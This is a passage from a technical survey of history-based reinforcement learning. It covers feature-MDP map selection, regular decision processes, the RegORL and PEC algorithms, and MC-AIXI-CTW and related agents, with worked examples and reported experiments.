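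Both BLB and UCB-MS need a Markov map on the list. Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this requirement, but the REGAL.D mistake affects their regret bound too. Their analysis of approximation error, which does not rely on REGAL.D, shows that if a map gets rewards and transition probabilities wrong by at most ε, the best average reward in the approximate MDP differs from the true one by at most ε(D + 1), where D is the environment's diameter. They also construct cases in which the difference exceeds εD/56. An error of 0.01 could matter a great deal when D is 50, because the upper limit is then 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

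### Regular decision processes

More recent work learns the states directly from data, without a list of maps. It assumes a regular decision process, in which a finite automaton reads the actions and observations. The automaton's current state and the next action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Sunehag and Hutter's acting case has the same form but also requires bounded memory.

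That requirement excludes simple tasks. In the T-maze, a signal at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end. An agent that wanders in the corridor can push the signal arbitrarily far into the past, so no fixed number of recent observations is enough, although an automaton only has to store which signal appeared. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* that the suffix trees used in work on feature MDPs cannot give optimal performance in such environments. The regret bounds for choosing among maps also help little, because they grow with the number of candidates, and the number of possible automata is exponential in the number of states.

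Most of these guarantees concern offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. RegORL, an algorithm that Cipollone and colleagues published in 2023, builds the automaton by merging histories into one state when their continuations look statistically alike. It finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability if there are enough episodes and the recorded behaviour covers everything the best policy would do.

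This comparison separates the two states in the coin-matching problem, which ICost could not do. The sequence "action 0, then observation 0 and reward 1" has probability 1/4 after observation 0 and probability 0 after observation 1. The continuations include actions as well as rewards, so they show that an action's effect depends on the state.

The number of episodes RegORL needs is inversely proportional to a distinguishability parameter. For each pair of states that the agent could be in at the same step, some sequence of events differs most in probability between the two. The parameter is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. In the T-maze under random movement, it shrinks exponentially with the length of the corridor, because any particular path to an informative cell is unlikely. Deb and colleagues instead compare broader events, such as whether a given signal ever appears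 again, whatever path the agent takes. In long enough episodes, the probability of such an event can differ by almost 1 between two states. In Mini-hall, the largest of their five test environments, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for FlexFringe, a leading program for learning automata.

Neither guarantee includes a way to check that the recorded behaviour distinguishes the states. Murjani and Patel's *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (October 2026) gives a related test, which determines whether data from a given policy can ever separate two candidate models. If both models assign the same probability to every history that the policy can produce, no amount of data from it will change the odds between them.

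Visiting every state does not prevent this. Murjani and Patel use a reduced T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". One model stores the initial signal and the other does not. After "wait", both predict a fair coin flip. After "run", the first model predicts the stored signal and the second still predicts a coin flip. A policy that always waits reaches each of the first model's two memory states with probability 1/2, but its data can never be used to tell which model is right. Theorem 34's condition on action shares would not rule out such a policy, since the share of "run" is always zero.

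Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, runs the two automata side by side and searches the pairs of states that the policy can reach. If the policy can take an action for which the two models predict different observations, data from that policy can separate them, and PEC returns the states and the action. If not, PEC certifies that data from that policy can never separate them. A search that allows more actions then finds an experiment that would, which in the reduced maze is "run". The search takes time proportional to the product of the two automata's sizes, the number of actions and the number of observations. PEC's results matched exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs of models tested.

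They also computed RegORL's distinguishability parameter in four small environments. It was exactly zero in three of them, so RegORL's guarantee did not apply. In the fourth, the assumption held only trivially, because the policy reached a single state at each step and there were no other states to compare it with. Adding the experiment that PEC identified made the parameter positive in all four.

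An agent that tries one promising action at a time can fail to find such an experiment. In all four environments, the first action alone gave no information about which model was correct, and in one of them the agent had to take two different actions in the right order. Uniformly random actions worked about as well as designed experiments in these small cases. But in a corridor where the informative action comes at step d, random actions find it with probability only about 2^−d. PEC needs two fully specified models to compare, and whether a dataset can identify one model from a class is still an open problem.

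## The case of working agents, compared with approximations of AIXI

The first working agent based on ΦMDP appeared in 2011, a year after the consistency proof. Its main rival was MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI by Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues. Both agents use suffix trees, also called context trees, in place of AIXI's class of all programs. ΦMDP selects one tree and solves the small decision process that the tree defines, while MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all trees up to a chosen depth and plans by search.

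### One map or a mixture

There are far too many trees to examine one by one. With two actions and two observations, a tree that looks back at most three steps can take about 210 billion forms. Because trees share branches, context tree weighting, the CTW in the name, can compute the weighted average of all their predictions in a single pass through one large tree. A tree whose code is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(-L) and gains weight when it predicts well.

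To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW uses this average as a simulator. It plays out many possible futures, concentrating on actions that did well in earlier simulations while still trying the others, and takes the action with the best average result. The agent never stores a policy, so it must repeat the search at every step. In a 2014 survey of feature reinforcement learning, Hutter and his co-authors give this as the reason it needs so much computation.

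In return, the mixture has a guarantee that holds from the first step. If the true environment has initial weight w, the expected squared prediction errors sum to at most ln(1/w) over all time, whatever actions the agent takes. For a tree with a code length of 50 bits, the bound is about 35. The consistency theorem instead gives only a time N of unknown size. But the mixture's bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, so the agent still needs to explore.

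ΦMDP gives up this protection, so if it selects a poor tree, no other tree corrects the predictions. But once it has a tree, it can look up the best action in a table.

### The 2011 experiments

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter published the first experiments with ΦMDP in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011). Their agent takes 5,000 random actions and then searches for a tree with a low cost on the resulting history. It considers only trees in which the current state, the next action and the next observation determine the next state.

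The search method, parallel tempering, runs ten searches side by side for 100 rounds, each proposing to split or merge nodes of its current tree. A search always accepts a change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, more often at a higher "temperature". Neighbouring searches occasionally swap trees, so that good trees move to cooler searches, which refine them, while hotter searches keep exploring.

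The agent then estimates transition probabilities and rewards for the chosen tree. To encourage exploration, it includes one imaginary maximum reward in each average. It solves the resulting MDP and continues with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for each state and action and adjusts it slightly after every step.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on four small tasks:

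| Task | What makes it hard | States found | Compared with MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Observations carry no information, so the agent must remember its moves | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps |
| Tiger | Sounds indicate the safe door with 85% accuracy | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps |
| Cheese maze | Several cells look the same | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 |
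| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 89 | Comparable |

The scores are averages over 10 runs, without error bars. ΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. ΦMDP also did better overall than U-tree and active-LZ, two other agents that learn from histories. U-tree grows its tree with local statistical tests, and active-LZ builds on Lempel-Ziv compression. Nguyen and colleagues conceded that MC-AIXI-CTW is "more principled" and limited their claim to problems that need only short-term memory.

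Agents with equal scores may all be playing suboptimally, as in Tiger, where listening gives a reward of −1, opening the safe door 10 and opening the other −100. Nguyen and colleagues report that ΦMDP, MC-AIXI-CTW and U-tree all learned to listen twice, open a door if the sounds agree, and otherwise listen once more and follow the majority. This rule is not optimal, although they describe it that way. After a two-to-one split, the favoured door is safe with probability only 0.85, so opening it loses 6.5 on average. The rule earns about 0.33 per step, whereas listening until one side leads by two earns about 1.08. A suffix tree can only approximate the better rule, because a long run of alternating sounds can end either in a tie or in a lead of one.

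### The reweighted cost

The agent did not minimise any of the costs that Sunehag and Hutter had analysed. It used a weighted version of the original cost:

Cost(Φ) = α·CL(states given actions) + (1 − α)·CL(rewards given states and actions)

In all four tasks, α was 0.1, so the state code had a weight of 0.1 and the reward code had a weight of 0.9. The agent multiplied the parameter penalty in both codes by β = 0.1 and left out the penalty for describing the map.

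Nguyen and colleagues chose a small α to emphasise reward prediction and widen the gap in cost between good and bad maps, which speeds up the search. They chose a small β so that the agent could choose a large map on limited data. With two actions and 5,000 steps, for example, the full penalty for the transition probabilities of the 89-state Kuhn poker map could reach about 37,700 bits, or more than 7 bits per step. The two weights together reduce that to 377 bits.

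They also said that both weights "can be ignored" when the number of samples is very large. This is true of β, which multiplies a term that grows only with log n. But α multiplies code lengths that grow in proportion to n, so its effect does not fade.

In the coin-matching example, equal weights lead to a tie, which the parameter penalty breaks in favour of the useless one-state map. With the 2011 weights, the costs at n = 1,000 are about 901 for one state and 103 for two, so the useful two-state map wins, and its lead grows with n. Returning to equal weights after collecting more data would reverse the choice.

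Even the 2011 weights can fail here if the agent learns to play well, because its rewards then become predictable without any state. If it acts at random for 5,000 steps and then always matches the coin, the one-state map has the lower cost again after about 170,000 steps in total. The 2011 agent avoided this because it selected a map only once. An agent that keeps selecting maps could avoid it by acting at random often enough to keep random steps above about 3% of its history.

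The choice of candidate maps also matters. In the random phase, a map that keeps only the latest reward scores the same as the useful map, because its states already contain the rewards, but it is useless for choosing actions. The 2011 trees could not include this map because they used only actions and observations.

No single value of α suits every environment, either. In Yang-Zhao and colleagues' counterexample to the original cost, the uninformative map still has the lower cost under the 2011 weights, by 0.073 to 0.089 per step. The informative map would have the lower cost only if α were below about 0.067.

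The 2014 survey credits the 2010 paper with proving the original cost consistent. This is reasonable when the weights are equal and the maps' states reveal the observations, because the original cost is then a penalised likelihood. With unequal weights, the sum is no longer the log-probability of any data. If all frequencies converge, minimising the reweighted cost still eventually selects the maps with the lowest limiting value, but those maps need not give the best model of anything.

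The search also departs from the theorem, which assumes the agent always finds the map with the lowest cost. Parallel tempering examines about a thousand candidates. Once a split lowers the cost, the search marks it as permanent and copies it into the other nine trees, even if a later tree would do better without it. A 2012 successor, CTMRL, computes the best tree exactly. On a large task, it took 100 million steps and needed so much memory that it had to discard its trees after every round of learning.

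### Scoring maps by the values they predict

A more radical change was to stop encoding states and rewards. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) argued that an agent only needs to predict its return, the total future reward discounted by a factor γ per step. A criterion that also requires a model of the states may select a larger map than the task needs, and is hard to combine with function approximation, in which the agent computes values from a list of features instead of storing one for each state.

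Their cost measures how well a map supports Q-learning:

Cost(Φ) = min over Q of ½ Σ Δₜ² + (c/2)·S·A·log₂ n

where Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and c is a constant. The error Δₜ is the difference between the value predicted for an action and the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted value of the next state. The second term adds a penalty for each entry in the table of values.

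This cost favours the two-state map in the coin-matching example. The two-state map predicts every value exactly, while the one-state map cannot predict whether an action will match, and its squared errors average 1/4. With c = 1 and 1,000 random steps, the totals are about 20 for two states and 135 for one. Good play does not reverse this ranking within any realistic time. After 5,000 random steps, the one-state map has a permanent error cost of about 1,250, while the extra penalty for the second state grows only with log n.

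A map can still lower the cost by including irrelevant detail. Daswani and colleagues show that, under a fixed policy, the average squared error converges to the error in the expected values plus the variance of the outcomes. A map can reduce that variance without improving any decision. For example, if a signal indicates the size of the next reward and no action can change that reward, adding states to track the signal lowers the cost.

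Daswani and colleagues note that the 2010 consistency argument also applies to any cost that is a sum of terms depending on a state, an action, the next state and the reward, provided that the frequencies of these combinations converge. They add that they cannot guarantee this convergence because of how their agent changes its policy. They expected an analysis of finite data to be more meaningful than this asymptotic result.

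The experiments compared the new cost with the original one over 30 runs. On Tiger, the agents performed about equally well, and both costs led to trees with 7 states. On the cheese maze, the value-based agent learned fastest, with 16 states at best, while the agent using the original cost converged only near the end. Rewards sometimes dropped suddenly when an agent changed its map, because it had not yet learned how to act in the new states. The consistency theorem does not rule out such map changes, since it allows an agent to keep switching among equally good maps.

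The largest test was Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings and a few other clues. The value-based agent, using function approximation, earned about as much reward as MC-AIXI-CTW over 350,000 steps. The value-based agent took 17.5 hours on one processor core and used 0.4 GB of memory, while MC-AIXI-CTW took 49.5 hours on eight cores and used 14.5 GB. The comparison rests on a single run. MC-AIXI-CTW also used a shortened memory and planned only two steps ahead, and a version with a longer memory ran out of space after 100,000 steps.

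### States that need not be Markov

Scoring maps by value raises the question of whether the states have to form an MDP at all. Hutter showed in 2014 that they do not. Let Q*(h, a) be the best achievable expected return after history h and action a. Suppose that whenever a map assigns two histories to the same state, their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent can then build an MDP on these states by averaging over the histories in each one, even if the real process on the states is not Markov. The best policy for that MDP loses at most

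2ε/(1 − γ)²

of the optimal value in the original environment.

The obvious way to satisfy the condition is to round the Q* values and group histories whose rounded values agree. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of ε′, this needs at most

(3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^A

states. The bound is the same for every environment, however complicated. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, for example, returns can be as high as 10, and nine million states are enough to stay within 1 of the optimum. The number grows exponentially with the number of actions, though Hutter gives a much smaller bound that depends on an unproved conjecture.

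Even if a map merges only histories that share the same best action, the agent can end up choosing a worse one. Hutter gives an example with two situations, 0 and 1, and an agent that cares only about the next reward. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in situation 0 and 1 in situation 1, and always leads to situation 0. Action β gives 0 in situation 0 and 1/2 in situation 1, and leads to each situation half the time. Action α is better in both situations. But if a map merges them, the data for α come almost entirely from situation 0, so α appears to give 1/6 while β appears to give 1/4, and the agent chooses β.

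Hutter concluded that requiring states to be even approximately Markov is too restrictive. This counts against using either the original cost or the sequence cost as a criterion for agents, since both may favour more states than good decisions need. But his construction does not provide an alternative criterion, because the map depends on Q*, and an agent that knew Q* would already know how to act. The result helps only if the agent's candidates include a suitable map and its learning method favours it. In 2014, no algorithm with a performance guarantee did this.

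### Selecting features for a mixture

Yang-Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches in their 2022 agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW. It chooses features of the history using a ΦMDP-style criterion, applies a context-tree mixture to the resulting states, and plans by Monte Carlo search. The features are true-or-false statements in a logical language, such as that the agent chose a particular action in more than a given share of recent steps. They can therefore depend on much earlier events than a suffix tree of practical depth can.

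Without the state code, the criterion selects the useful map over the one-state map in the coin-matching example. But dropping that code also removes the only substantial penalty on a map that just stores the latest reward, so the designer has to exclude such maps from the list.

The agent does not minimise this criterion directly. For each possible reward, it looks for combinations of features and actions that make the reward much more likely than usual, so that it does not overlook rare rewards in favour of common ones. It repeats this on many random subsets of the features and keeps the features that often prove necessary. Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe the result as an approximate minimum and leave the theory of the method to future work.

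The agent matched or beat two methods that build decision trees, one of them U-tree, on four small tasks: a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a taxi problem, a betting game and a bank-surveillance problem. The main test was an epidemic simulated on a network of 1,133 people. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine some share of it, starting with the best-connected people. It had 1,489 candidate features and kept between 23 and 34.

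When infections were heavily penalized and vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly and ended the outbreak quickly. With stronger vaccines, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only occasionally. The decision-tree methods did not improve with training in the epidemic tests. Φ-AIXI-CTW also did not improve when random forests, a standard feature-selection method, replaced its own method, so much of its success depended on choosing the right features. The agent also kept vaccinating people after further doses had stopped helping, because no available feature recorded how many doses they had received. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not compare Φ-AIXI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW.

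Approximations of AIXI still commonly use a mixture for learning and a separate method for choosing actions, as Φ-AIXI-CTW does. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) describe practical versions this way in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. They also mention an alternative, Self-AIXI, which averages over policies and predicts its own future actions instead of searching through possible plans.
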